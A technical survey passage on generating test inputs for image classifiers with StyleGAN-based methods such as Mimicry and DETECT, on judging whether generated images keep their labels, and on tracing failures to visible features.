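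Validity is a misleading measure for the ImageNet images because it counts images that people assign to a third class, and these are poor tests of the boundary between the source and target classes. Participants saw the source class in 18.8% of judgements and the target class in 6.4%, so at most 25.2% of judgements named either one. Since validity was 71.1%, at least 45.9% of judgements named only some other class. Some of these may be understandable confusions, because the ten classes include three kinds of shark and two kinds of ray.

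The blur is easy to detect automatically. Weißl and colleagues subtract the finished image from the starting one, apply an edge-detection filter, and measure the variance of the result. A low value suggests that the search has only softened the picture. The measure does not work for DeepJanus, whose black-and-white drawings have sharp edges everywhere.

### Which layers the search used

Weißl and colleagues also found that with the novelty objective, many final weights were near 0 or 1, so the blends resembled the original layer swapping. Without it, the weights on CIFAR-10 were spread more evenly. The novelty formula probably explains this, because lists of weights made of 0s and 1s are the furthest apart. The extreme weights may therefore be due more to the objective than to where the classifier's boundary lies.

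On CIFAR-10 with novelty on, the coarse layers tended to have low weights. In the blending formula, a lower weight means more of the target, so the overall shape should come mainly from the target class. But participants saw the source class in 47% of judgements and the target in only 9%. The plotted weights may be reversed relative to the formula, so a tester should check the code before drawing conclusions about shape or colour.

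A simpler way to find which layers matter is to repeat a finished test, restoring one layer at a time to the source vector. If the classifier's answer returns to 5 only after restoring the coarse layers, the change depended on shape. The later section on visible features describes changing single channels within a layer.

### Later tests of Mimicry

In 2026, Weissl and colleagues, including several of Mimicry's developers, used Mimicry as a baseline for their diffusion-based method. They replaced its objectives with their own, which push the image fully into the target class, and allowed about 2,700 predictions per test instead of 15,000. On ten ImageNet classes, Mimicry changed the predicted class in 82% to 95% of tests, depending on the classifier.

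The escape ratios were 0.52, 0.12 and 0.25 for the three classifiers. The 0.52 was for a WideResNet-50, the same kind of network for which the original study reported 0.07. The two figures are not comparable because the later study used different objectives and a different budget, and counted a test as escaped if the classifier's new prediction was not one of its top two for the starting image.

People said that the original class was still present in 28.7% of the Mimicry images and 78.7% of the diffusion method's images. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the images an average realism of 0.388 for Mimicry and 0.750 for the diffusion method. Two groups, of 11 and 9 people, each saw one Mimicry image per class. Two separate studies have thus found that most of Mimicry's ImageNet images lose their original class.

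The same paper shows that Mimicry needs a clear target class. On a task with yes-or-no facial attributes, such as whether a person wears glasses, Mimicry changed the classifier's prediction in only 1% of tests. The generator for that task took no attribute labels, so Mimicry could not reliably generate a target image.

The comparison by Duan and colleagues, described earlier, also covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For one classifier, Mimicry changed the prediction 5,614 times and SINVAD 942 times. As on MNIST, nobody checked whether the true class had changed too.

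### Trading variety for validity

StyleGAN has a simple control, truncation, that can make blended images more realistic. It pulls each vector toward the average $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

At $\psi = 1$ the vector does not change, at $\psi = 0.6$ it keeps 60% of its distance from the average, and at $\psi = 0$ every face becomes the same average face. Vectors near the average produce images that resemble more of the training images, so image quality is usually better, but unusual images disappear. The tester can also truncate only the coarse layers, which leaves colours and fine details unchanged.

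Merabishvili and colleagues studied the effect on tests for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their main method blends a source vector with one from a rival class, using a single weight $\lambda$ on the rival vector for all the chosen layers. A binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that changes the classifier's prediction. If the prediction changes at $\lambda = 0.5$, the search tries 0.25, and if it does not change there, 0.375. Ten steps fix $\lambda$ to within a thousandth, so this takes far less computation than Mimicry's full search. The search is reliable only if the prediction changes once along the line between the two vectors. If it changes to the rival class, back, and then to the rival class again, the search may miss the first change.

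The second method uses no rival image. It lowers $\psi$ in fixed steps until the classifier's answer changes. (The paper's abstract calls this random truncation, though only the starting vectors are random.)

For each setting, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 images that changed the classifier's answer while staying very similar to their source. Two people decided whether each image was a valid example of the source class. The accepted images are usable failures. Variety is the average perceptual distance (LPIPS) between accepted images, so a higher value means the images look more different from one another. The adaptive setting lowers $\psi$ for each seed only as far as needed to get an acceptable starting image.

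| Dataset | Method | Seeds used | Usable failures out of 25 | Variety | Reported fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixing, $\psi = 1$ | 504 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.18% |
| MNIST | Mixing, $\psi = 0.6$ | 455 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.39% |
| MNIST | Mixing, $\psi = 0.5$ | 448 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.79% |
| MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 | 9.31% |
| MNIST | Truncation only | 499 | 19 | 0.156 | 3.80% |
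| Fashion MNIST | Mixing, $\psi = 1$ | 431 | 23 | 0.240 | 5.33% |
| Fashion MNIST | Mixing, $\psi = 0.6$ | 392 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.12% |
| Fashion MNIST | Mixing, $\psi = 0.5$ | 526 | 25 | 0.170 | 4.75% |
| Fashion MNIST | Mixing, adaptive | 169 | 22 | 0.214 | 13.0% |
| Fashion MNIST | Truncation only | 93 | 25 | 0.227 | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, $\psi = 1$ | 275 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, $\psi = 0.6$ | 158 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7% |
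| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, $\psi = 0.5$ | 118 | 16 | 0.338 | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixing, adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 | 5.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | Truncation only | 266 | 16 | 0.386 | 6.01% |

The fault rate is the number of usable failures divided by the number of seeds, so it measures how productive the method is, not how often the classifier makes mistakes.

For mixing on MNIST, lowering $\psi$ from 1 to 0.6 raised the number of usable failures from 11 to 20 and reduced variety by 22%, the best trade-off in the study. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced variety by 10% and added four usable failures, which could easily be chance with 25 images. On Fashion MNIST, variety fell by 31%, and the change added only one usable failure because people already accepted nearly all the images without truncation.

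The adaptive setting did well on the two simpler datasets. On MNIST it needed about 11 seeds per usable failure, compared with 46 without truncation, and had the highest variety of any setting. Twelve of its 15 usable failures came from seeds that would have failed the initial check at $\psi = 1$. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference.

The results only partly support the abstract's claim that mixing does better than truncation alone. On Fashion MNIST, the fault rate was 26.8% for truncation alone and at most 13.0% for mixing. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, mixing had a higher fault rate only at some settings. The paper's discussion calls truncation alone the most efficient way to find faults, which also doesn't fit the abstract.

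Moving toward the average can make a classifier fail. In one MNIST example, people rejected the image at $\psi = 1$ but accepted it at 0.55, where the classifier changed its answer. The choice of average may contribute to such failures. If $\bar{w}$ is averaged over all classes, truncation pulls a shirt toward a mixture of shirts, shoes and bags, which weakens the features that identify it as a shirt as well as its unusual ones. A separate average for each class would avoid this, and a tester can compare the two on a few dozen seeds.

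For mixing, a $\psi$ of about 0.6 is a reasonable first choice if people reject many of the images generated at $\psi = 1$. The tester should still run some searches without truncation, because truncation removes unusual images, which may include the ones the classifier handles worst.

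## Deciding the correct label of a generated input

Latent search often returns images whose class has changed or is unclear. In the study by Riccio and Tonella, two people agreed about 99 MNIST images made by DLFuzz, a tool that adds slight noise to pixels, and 98 of these still showed the original digit. For SINVAD, which searches a latent space, 56 out of 96 did. Pixel changes can also alter the label, since DLFuzz preserved it in only half of its valid SVHN images.

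### Why a search returns doubtful images

Suppose a line of images leads from a clear 4, at position 0, to a clear 9, at position 1. People see a 4 up to 0.45 and a 9 from 0.55 onward, and disagree in between. A search starts at 0 and stops when the classifier's answer changes.

| Where the classifier switches from 4 to 9 | What the search returns | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A clear 4 labelled 9 | A real mistake |
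| 0.50 | An ambiguous image labelled 9 | No clear mistake |
| 0.70 | A clear 9 labelled 9 | A correct answer counted as a failure |

With a good classifier, the switch happens close to where people would also change the label, so the search returns more ambiguous images. The bottom row is worse because the search misses real failures. Between 0.55 and 0.70, the classifier labels clear 9s as 4s, but the search passes over these images because 4 is still the expected label.

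Random sampling has a similar problem. Suppose 980 of 1,000 generated images keep their label and 20 turn into another class. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of clear images makes about ten mistakes on the 980. It also classifies nearly all of the other 20 correctly, but the tester counts these as about 20 more failures because the classifier's answers don't match the original labels. About two thirds of the apparent failures are label errors, although 98% of the images kept their label.

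*DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that edits existing images, shows the same pattern. It reports that people found the original label preserved in 299 of 300 edited images, but accepted only 82.7% of the images that the classifier got wrong.

### How each source of a label fails

A label inherited from a seed is correct only if the generated image still belongs to the seed's class, and no fixed distance in the latent space guarantees that. Closing the top of a 4 can turn it into a 9, even though this changes far fewer pixels than slanting the whole digit, which leaves it a 4.

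The seed's own label can also be wrong. If an image of a 9 is labeled 4 in the test set, the search discards it when the classifier predicts 9 but keeps it when the classifier predicts 4. In *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025) flagged only 24 of the 10,000 MNIST test labels as wrong. They flagged 6,546 of 50,000 labels for ImageNet, but their method agreed with human annotations on only 57% of that dataset, so the true number is uncertain.

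A conditional generator is trained on typical latent vectors, so its output may not match the requested label if the search moves to unusual ones. In the MNIST benchmark by Maryam and colleagues, 25 of the conditional GAN's 67 valid images showed a different digit from the one requested.

A second classifier can also supply a label, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier under test. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared eight classifiers with human votes on two datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each CIFAR-10 test image, and FER+ has up to ten votes for the expression in each photo of a face. The eight classifiers agreed on a label for 1,195 FER+ images on which people disagreed, and that label was wrong for 103 of them. On CIFAR-10H, the shared label was wrong for only 8 of 5,044 such images. Agreement between models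 is therefore much better evidence of the correct label for objects than for facial expressions.

Agreement among classifiers does not show that an image is clear. The eight classifiers agreed on 93% of the CIFAR-10H images that got a unanimous human vote, and on 78% of the others. The 78% overstates the problem, because a single dissenting vote out of 51 counted as human disagreement.

Automated validators check whether an image resembles the training data, not whether it has kept its label, so a clear 1 passes even if its expected label is 5. Riccio and Tonella tested DAIV and SelfOracle, which both use a VAE to reconstruct an image and reject it if the reconstruction is poor. Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's SVHN images, although few of these had kept their label.

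### Four possible outcomes

Human judgement is the best source of a label, but a majority vote discards useful information. In an invented example, 20 people label each image, the expected label is 4, and the classifier outputs 9.

| Outcome | Votes for 4 | Votes for 9 | Votes for "not a digit" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, label kept | 19 | 1 | 0 | The classifier is wrong |
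| Clear image, class changed | 1 | 19 | 0 | The expected label is wrong |
| Ambiguous image | 11 | 9 | 0 | Either answer is defensible |
| Invalid image | 2 | 1 | 17 | No digit is a correct answer |

Only the top row shows a usable failure. A majority vote would also count the ambiguous image as a usable failure, because the label 4 wins by two votes.

The shares of the vote form a soft label, which for the ambiguous image is 0.55 for 4 and 0.45 for 9. Singh and Pakrashi measure the disagreement with normalised entropy,

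$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p_i$ is the share of votes for class $i$. It is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split among all the classes. With ten classes, the 19–1 vote scores 0.09 and the 11–9 vote 0.30.

Either answer is defensible for the ambiguous image, but near-certainty is not. The log loss shows this by comparing the classifier's probabilities $q_i$ with the soft label:

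$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log q_i$$

If the classifier gives 4 and 9 a probability of 0.5 each, the loss is 0.69, close to the lowest possible value. If it gives 9 a probability of 0.99 and 4 a probability of 0.01, the loss is 2.54. Giving 0.99 to 4, the majority answer, is only slightly better, with a loss of 2.08. The tester should therefore save the classifier's probabilities with each image.

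### Generating ambiguous images

Testing how a classifier handles ambiguity requires ambiguous images, and ordinary test sets contain few. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) looked through the 300 MNIST test images with the most uncertain predictions and found only 18 that were possibly ambiguous.

An image $x$ is called truly ambiguous if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for more than one class $c$. Here $P$ is the correct probability of the class given the image, not the classifier's output, so an image on the classifier's decision boundary need not be ambiguous.

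Their tool, AmbiGuess, works without the classifier under test:

1. It trains a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. In a latent space for all ten digits, the path from 0 to 7 might cross the region of the 4s.
2. During training, a discriminator compares the encoded images with random draws from two Gaussian clouds, one for each class, and the encoder learns to match the clouds. If their centres are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), for example, the space around (0, 0) stays almost empty, and vectors there tend to decode to mixtures of the two classes.
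3. AmbiGuess divides the space between the clouds into cells and drops those whose centre clearly favours one class. It draws more often from cells where a small move changes the image a lot, which increases variety.
4. It labels each image and discards those for which the two class probabilities differ by more than a set limit.

The labels come from the discriminator's scores $D$ for how well a latent vector $z$ fits each class:

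$$P(c_1 \mid z) = \frac{D(z, c_1)}{D(z, c_1) + D(z, c_2)}$$

For the test sets, the limit was 0.25, so each class has a probability between 0.375 and 0.625. Weiss and colleagues made 10,000 test images each for MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

They then checked whether the two classes a classifier rated most likely were the intended pair. This was true for 95% of the MNIST images and 87% of the Fashion MNIST images when the training data included other AmbiGuess images, and for 32% and 14% when the classifiers had trained only on ordinary images.

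The high figures are weak evidence that people would find the images ambiguous, because those classifiers had already learned from similar images. The label also depends on where the latent vector lies, not on how the decoded image looks. Weiss and colleagues reviewed 300 images per dataset themselves but did not use independent assessors. They thought few MNIST images were bad, though one that was meant to be ambiguous between 0 and 1 would look like a plain 0 to most people. Many Fashion MNIST images were overlays of two garments, which a real photograph would not show. A tester should have several people label each image in a sample before trusting the soft labels.

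### Detecting ambiguous images

Weiss and colleagues used their images to test 16 supervisors, which are methods for flagging predictions that are likely to be wrong. Each supervisor's score is the probability that it rates a random problem image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. These are some of the MNIST results.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
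|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the classifier's probabilities | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Entropy from an ensemble of 20 networks | 0.97 | – | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Surprise adequacy (MDSA version) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The invalid images were pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier. No supervisor worked well for every kind of image. Supervisors that use the classifier's probabilities were best at finding ambiguous images, while surprise adequacy and reconstruction error were better at finding invalid and adversarial ones. Surprise adequacy scored most of the ambiguous images as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

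After a boundary search, filtering out ambiguous failures by the entropy of the classifier's probabilities would also discard usable failures. The search stops where the top two probabilities are nearly equal, so the entropy is high for every image it returns, including a clear 4 that the classifier almost labels correctly.

The 0.97 may also be too optimistic for an ordinary classifier, because the classifiers in this experiment were also trained on ambiguous images. Those in Singh and Pakrashi's study were trained with a single label per image, and the entropy of their predictions correlated only weakly with human disagreement. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+.

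### Are ambiguous inputs false alarms?

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one that a person can confidently label. A digit halfway between 4 and 9 is invalid by this definition, so reporting it as a failure is a false alarm. Weissl and colleagues take a similar view in their diffusion-based study, which let assessors answer "Unsure" when they couldn't decide whether an image had kept its class. They counted a high share of such answers against the test generator. Treating ambiguous images as invalid makes sense if the tester wants a list of mistakes for developers to fix, because more training can't teach a model the correct label for an image that doesn't have one.

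Weiss and colleagues argue that ambiguous inputs are proper tests of whether a system detects its own uncertainty. Their example is an ultrasound image with too little information to show whether a patient has cancer. A reliable probability would help the patient decide about further examinations, while a confident answer could mislead them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes the related argument that reducing a divided vote to one training label makes a model overconfident.

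Which view is right depends mostly on how people will use the classifier's output. If a cheque reader must always return a digit, neither 4 nor 9 is a mistake on an image that could be either. If it can pass unclear cheques to a clerk, it should pass this one on, and reading the digit with 99% confidence is a fault even if the guess is correct. The tester should therefore list ambiguous images separately and judge the classifier's confidence on them, not its answer.

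The votes can set a limit on that confidence. When 9 of 20 people choose the label 9, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all people who would choose it is about 26% to 66%. A probability of 0.47 for that label is within this range, but 0.99 is far above it.

A search that stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes is unlikely to find this kind of overconfidence, because the classifier is unsure at that point. AmbiGuess is better suited to finding it because it generates inputs without using the classifier.

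Soft labels are also useful for retraining the classifier on the test images. Giving the 11–9 image the single label 4 would teach the classifier to be certain about an image people disagreed on. According to *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), the researchers who released CIFAR-10H showed that training on the full distribution of votes has value.

### Collecting labels from people

In a sound labelling procedure, the assessors see the images in random order and do not see the expected labels or the classifier's predictions.

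Assessors choose from all the classes, plus "none of these" and "could be more than one". Without "none of these", they would have to assign a class to an invalid image. A task with 1,000 classes needs a shorter list. For ImageNet, Maryam and colleagues offered the expected class, the eight classes the classifier predicted most often, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects".

Maryam and colleagues, like Riccio and Tonella, put an attention check in each survey (an image with an obvious answer) and rejected workers who got it wrong. Both groups also admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. Someone choosing at random among 12 options would pass one check about 8% of the time and two checks less than 1% of the time.

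Including some real held-out images with known labels among the generated images that people label shows how often they disagree about ordinary data. If they disagree about a fifth of the real house numbers, similar disagreement about the generated ones does not suggest that the generator is bad.

**Several assessors and a fixed rule.** Both studies left out images on which two people disagreed. This removes many ambiguous images but counts others as clear. If 55% of people read an image as a 4 and 45% as a 9, two random assessors will agree about half the time, and the image will then be kept.

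The table compares some rules for calling an image clear. The clear image is one that 95% of people label correctly, and the ambiguous image has the 55–45 split.

| Rule | Clear image accepted | Ambiguous image called clear | Average votes for a clear image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 agree | 90% | 51% | 2 |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 98% | 39% | 5 |
| At least 8 of 10 agree | 99% | 13% | 10 |
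| All of 5 agree, or at least 8 of 10 after 5 more votes | 99% | 16% | About 6 |

The bottom rule is a good default because it is almost as accurate as always asking ten people and costs much less. Images that fail it count as invalid if at least half of the votes are for "none", and as ambiguous otherwise. The tester should choose the rule before seeing any votes and report the number of images in each of the four outcomes.

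One person's stated confidence does not replace a vote. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge statements about images, found that annotators can be confident even in contested cases. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) brought in a third person to settle disagreements for 99 model answers about images. This gives every case a label, but the labels don't show which cases were ambiguous.

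**An error estimate.** When there are too many images to check, the tester can label a random sample. Suppose a search returns 2,000 misclassification-inducing inputs and people check 200, of which 72 (36%) are usable failures. The standard error for a sample of $n$ images from a total of $N$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{n}{N}\Big)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{200} \times 0.9} \approx 0.032$$

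so the full set contains about 720 usable failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 590 to 850. If many of the images come from the same few seeds, they resemble one another and the true uncertainty is larger. Sampling seeds first, then one image from each, avoids this.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so it could label generated images at far lower cost than people. *GenOlympiad* (2026) found that its automated judging agreed with the answers of 41 people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated images. On 117 of those questions, instructing the model to ground its answer in visual evidence raised agreement from 68.4% to 91.5%.

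The choice of model matters just as much. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compared four models' labels with expert labels for the same 2,400 generated images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.47 to 0.81.

The evidence on labelling digits is older and much less encouraging. In 2025, Pang and colleagues tested four vision-language models and found 70% to 82% agreement with human labels on CIFAR-10, but only 37% to 52% on MNIST. Newer models may do much better. The models also tended to avoid answering "none". For example, one chose "reel" for a porcupine when no option fitted. A judge with this tendency would assign classes to invalid images.

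Pang and colleagues also combined the models' answers with label-cleaning tools and the original labels to produce soft labels. The soft label for one MNIST digit was 54% 9 and 46% 4. These percentages come from weighted votes by models, so they may not match how people would split between the two digits.

*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) compared people's and models' ratings of how well generated images matched their prompts. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with one another. Ratings from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.56 with people's ratings.

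None of these studies used images from a latent search. Such a search selects images that confuse one neural network. These images may also confuse the judge, so agreement could be lower than on ordinary images. More judges may not help much if they make the same errors. For this reason, *VRIQ* (2026) used a second judge from a different model family when checking written descriptions of images.

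Before using a judge, the tester should compare its answers with human votes on a random sample from the same search. The sample also makes it possible to correct the judge's totals. Let precision be the share of the images the judge accepts that people also accept, and recall the share of the images people accept that the judge also accepts. Then

$$\text{actual rate} = \text{judge's rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

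*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* provides example numbers, although its judge was used to detect answers that described something other than the image shown. The judge's rate was 39.0%, with a precision of 0.604 and a recall of 0.957. The formula gives 24.6%, the same rate that people found.

The correction fixes the total but does not show which images the judge got wrong. At that precision, the judge would be wrong on about 40 of every 100 images it accepts as usable failures, so people should still check each accepted image before developers act on it.

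## Tracing failures to visible features

Suppose a smile classifier gets 40 generated faces wrong, and people confirm that all 40 are usable failures. The developers still don't know what to fix. The faces may share glasses, dim lighting or a turned head, or they may have nothing in common. Looking through them can suggest a cause, but it is more reliable to change one visible feature at a time and measure how the classifier's output changes.

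### What disentanglement means

This method needs a generator with some disentanglement, meaning that moving along one latent direction changes only one visible feature. Adding random noise almost never changes just one feature, because it changes every number in the latent vector at once. In a space of 100 dimensions, only about a tenth of a random step's length lies along any direction chosen beforehand, such as one that adds glasses. The rest of the step changes other things, so if the classifier then fails, the tester can't tell which change was responsible.

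Changing a single latent number may not isolate one visible feature either. GAN training rewards realistic images regardless of what each number controls, so one number may affect glasses, age and hair together.

With a suitable generator, the tester can trace a failure in five steps:

1. Find latent directions or style channels (explained below) that strongly affect the classifier's output.
2. Change one of them at a time and keep everything else fixed.
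3. Ask people to describe the visible change, without telling them how the classifier responded.
4. Make the same change to images from new seeds, and check that it looks the same and has the same effect on the classifier.
5. Test the suspected feature on real images.

The seeds in step 4 must be new because step 1 picks the largest effects out of thousands, and some of those will be large by chance.

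### Style channels

Each StyleGAN layer computes a style from the vector $w$. A style channel is one number in that style, and it controls one feature map. The version of StyleGAN2 that generates face images 1,024 pixels wide has 9,088 style channels, 3,040 of which affect only colour.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) compared these channels with the numbers in $w$ and in the original latent vector $z$ in *StyleSpace Analysis*. They generated 500,000 faces and used trained classifiers to detect 31 attributes, such as grey hair and lipstick. They then scored disentanglement (how far each latent number was linked to only one attribute) and completeness (how far each attribute was linked to only one number), each with a maximum of 1.

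| Latent space | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| $w$ | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 |

This is probably because each number in $w$ affects the styles of whole layers, while a style channel affects a single feature map. But the scores cover only the 31 attributes, so a channel that changed both the glasses and the background could still score well.

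To find the channels for an attribute, Wu and colleagues took a few images that have it and compared their styles with the average. For each image, they calculated how many standard deviations channel $u$ lay from its average over all generated images. With $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ as the mean and standard deviation of these differences, the channel's relevance is

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

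If a channel averages 2 standard deviations above its overall mean in faces with glasses and varies by 0.5 between those faces, its relevance is 4. If it averages 1 above and varies by 2, its relevance is 0.5. When Wu and colleagues searched only channels acting on the relevant part of the face, 20 example images were enough to put a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time for three attributes they tested.

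A tester can apply the same formula to failures, since the style of every generated image is known. But with 20 failures and 6,048 channels, one or two channels would reach a relevance of 1 by chance, so the result is only a list of candidates for the next steps.

Some attributes have no channel of their own. Wu and colleagues found at least one clean channel for 16 of 26 attributes, including glasses, smiling and grey hair. They found none for "young", which depends on several channels, such as those for wrinkles and grey hair.

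### Training the generator to explain the classifier

An ordinary generator may not produce the details that the classifier relies on. *Explaining in Style* (2021) presents StylEx, which deals with this by including the classifier in the training of a StyleGAN2. An encoder turns a real image $x$ into a latent vector, and the generator uses that vector and the classifier's output $C(x)$ to make a copy $x'$. Besides the usual GAN and reconstruction losses, training minimises

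$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

This penalises the generator if the classifier's output changes between the original and the copy.

StylEx then searches for the channels that most affect the classifier's output. To explain the label "dog", it takes images that the classifier labels "cat", raises and lowers each channel, and measures the average change in the "dog" score. It picks the channel with the largest average effect, sets aside the images whose score changed a lot with that channel, and repeats the search on the rest.

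The researchers measured how often changing up to ten channels flipped the classifier's answer, using 1,000 images for each classifier. For the first column of results, they used a standard StyleGAN2 and picked channels by comparing average styles, as Wu and colleagues did. For the second, they still used a generator trained without the classifier but picked channels by their measured effect.

| Classifier | Average styles | Measured effect | Full StylEx |
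|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased retina | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Age, as people perceive it | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Gender, as people perceive it | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

For faces, nearly all the gain came from measuring each channel's effect, so a tester with a good face generator has little reason to train a new one. For leaves and retinas, the special training made a large difference. Without it, the generator produced only healthy retinas, so no channel could show what disease looks like. However, StylEx needs a new generator for each classifier.

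People could usually recognise the changes. Participants watched four animations of one channel and described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top channel of the age classifier, all of them used the word "glasses". The researchers warn that these changes show what affects the classifier, not what determines the true label; glasses, for example, don't change a person's age.

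### Feature-aware test generation

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* turns this kind of analysis into a testing tool called DETECT. A feature is relevant if changing it can change the correct label, and irrelevant if it never does. An irrelevant feature is spurious if changing it can still move the classifier's output by more than a threshold $\tau$:

$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau$$

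Here $x$ and $x'$ differ only in that feature, and $F_t$ is the logit for class $t$, the raw score that the classifier converts into a probability. For a classifier that detects glasses, the presence of glasses is relevant and eyebrow shape is not.

DETECT generates an image from a random seed and calculates the gradient of the logit with respect to every style channel. The gradient shows which channels affect the logit most for that image and which way to move them. DETECT keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer and the top five in each of the finest layers. It then changes each channel separately by a fixed step and records those that lower the logit by more than 40%.

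A vision-language model then receives the original image, the changed image and a mask showing where they differ. For the glasses classifier, it outputs only whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. A majority vote over several images determines whether the channel is relevant or spurious. For relevant channels, DETECT searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction, and the vision-language model relabels the resulting image. Images from spurious channels keep their original label.

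The screening takes about six seconds per image if DETECT averages the gradients over ten noisy copies. Without access to gradients, it has to try all 9,088 channels, which takes 140 seconds. The channels it found this way also had much weaker effects, lowering the logit by an average of 0.06 instead of 0.58.

#### Comparison with Mimicry

The researchers compared Mimicry with a simplified DETECT that skips the relevance check. They used 50 seeds and four tasks: detecting glasses, classifying gender, detecting cars and telling apart 78 dog breeds. Similarity measures how closely the image's structure after the change matches its structure before, with 1 meaning identical.

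| Task | Boundary distance, DETECT | Boundary distance, Mimicry | Similarity, DETECT | Similarity, Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.060 | 2.996 | 0.731 | 0.420 |
| Gender | 0.566 | 1.867 | 0.714 | 0.415 |
| Cars | 0.644 | 0.259 | 0.759 | 0.332 |
| Dog breeds | 0.457 | 0.422 | 0.819 | 0.157 |

DETECT's images stayed more similar to their originals than Mimicry's on every task, as expected when only one channel changes. DETECT got closer to the decision boundary on the two face tasks, but Mimicry got closer for cars, and the difference for dogs was not significant. Mimicry was at a disadvantage on faces because the face generator took no class labels.

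Using only relevant channels can also make the search worse. On gender, the full version of DETECT had a boundary distance of 2.442, worse than Mimicry's. The researchers suggest that gender depends on many features across the face, so changing a few relevant channels is not enough.

DETECT took 1.3 to 3.8 seconds per test, while Mimicry took 12 to 97 seconds. DETECT's times probably exclude the screening, but DETECT would still be much faster on most tasks if the screening added six seconds.

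#### Spurious features in two accurate classifiers

The most interesting experiment compared two glasses classifiers with almost the same accuracy. The researchers had fully retrained one, a standard image network called ResNet50 (99.70%), but had trained only the last layers of the other, a vision transformer called SWAG (99.17%). They tested each with 88 seeds. The counts below include only channels that affected more than one image.

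| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Influential changes, relevant | 329 | 55 |
| Influential changes, spurious | 86 | 113 |
| Channels, relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Channels, spurious | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share of channels | 65% | 41% |

ResNet50's spurious features included frame style, eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded more to lighting and face width. The researchers conclude that SWAG relies more on irrelevant features, perhaps because most of its network was not adapted to the task. This explanation remains a guess because the study compared only one network of each kind.

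The channel counts are also inconsistent. The relevant and spurious channels total 104 for ResNet50 and 95 for SWAG, but the paper reports only 94 and 60 selected channels. Some channels may count as both, but then more than half of SWAG's would, which the majority vote was supposed to prevent. If we count changes instead of channels, the relevant share is 79% for ResNet50 and 33% for SWAG, so ResNet50's share is still higher, and by a wider margin.

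A spurious change is also not necessarily a failure. When a yes-or-no classifier's logit falls from 10 to 6, its probability falls only from 99.995% to 99.75%. This 40% drop in the logit is enough to make a channel influential, although the classifier is still almost certain. Some drops may even be right, because a good classifier should be less sure of glasses when dim lighting or a thinner frame makes them harder to see.

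The relevance check can miss real problems too. DETECT treats a channel as relevant if it clearly changes the glasses, and ignores small side effects. If the channel also makes the eyebrows heavier, the check could miss a classifier's reliance on eyebrows.

As a second baseline, the researchers tried SpRAy, which makes heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each answer and groups similar heatmaps. Most of the heatmaps highlighted the area around the glasses, which doesn't show whether the classifier used the glasses or the eyebrows. Changing features has an advantage over highlighting pixels here, but this comparison is based on looking at examples.

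#### Retraining on the tests

Finally, the researchers retrained ResNet50's last layer on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated images. Accuracy on held-out generated images rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%. The held-out images came from the same generator and got their labels from the same vision-language model, so they may closely resemble the ones used for retraining. The researchers did not check whether the spurious features affected the classifier's predictions on real photographs.

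### Assuming that some layers don't affect the label

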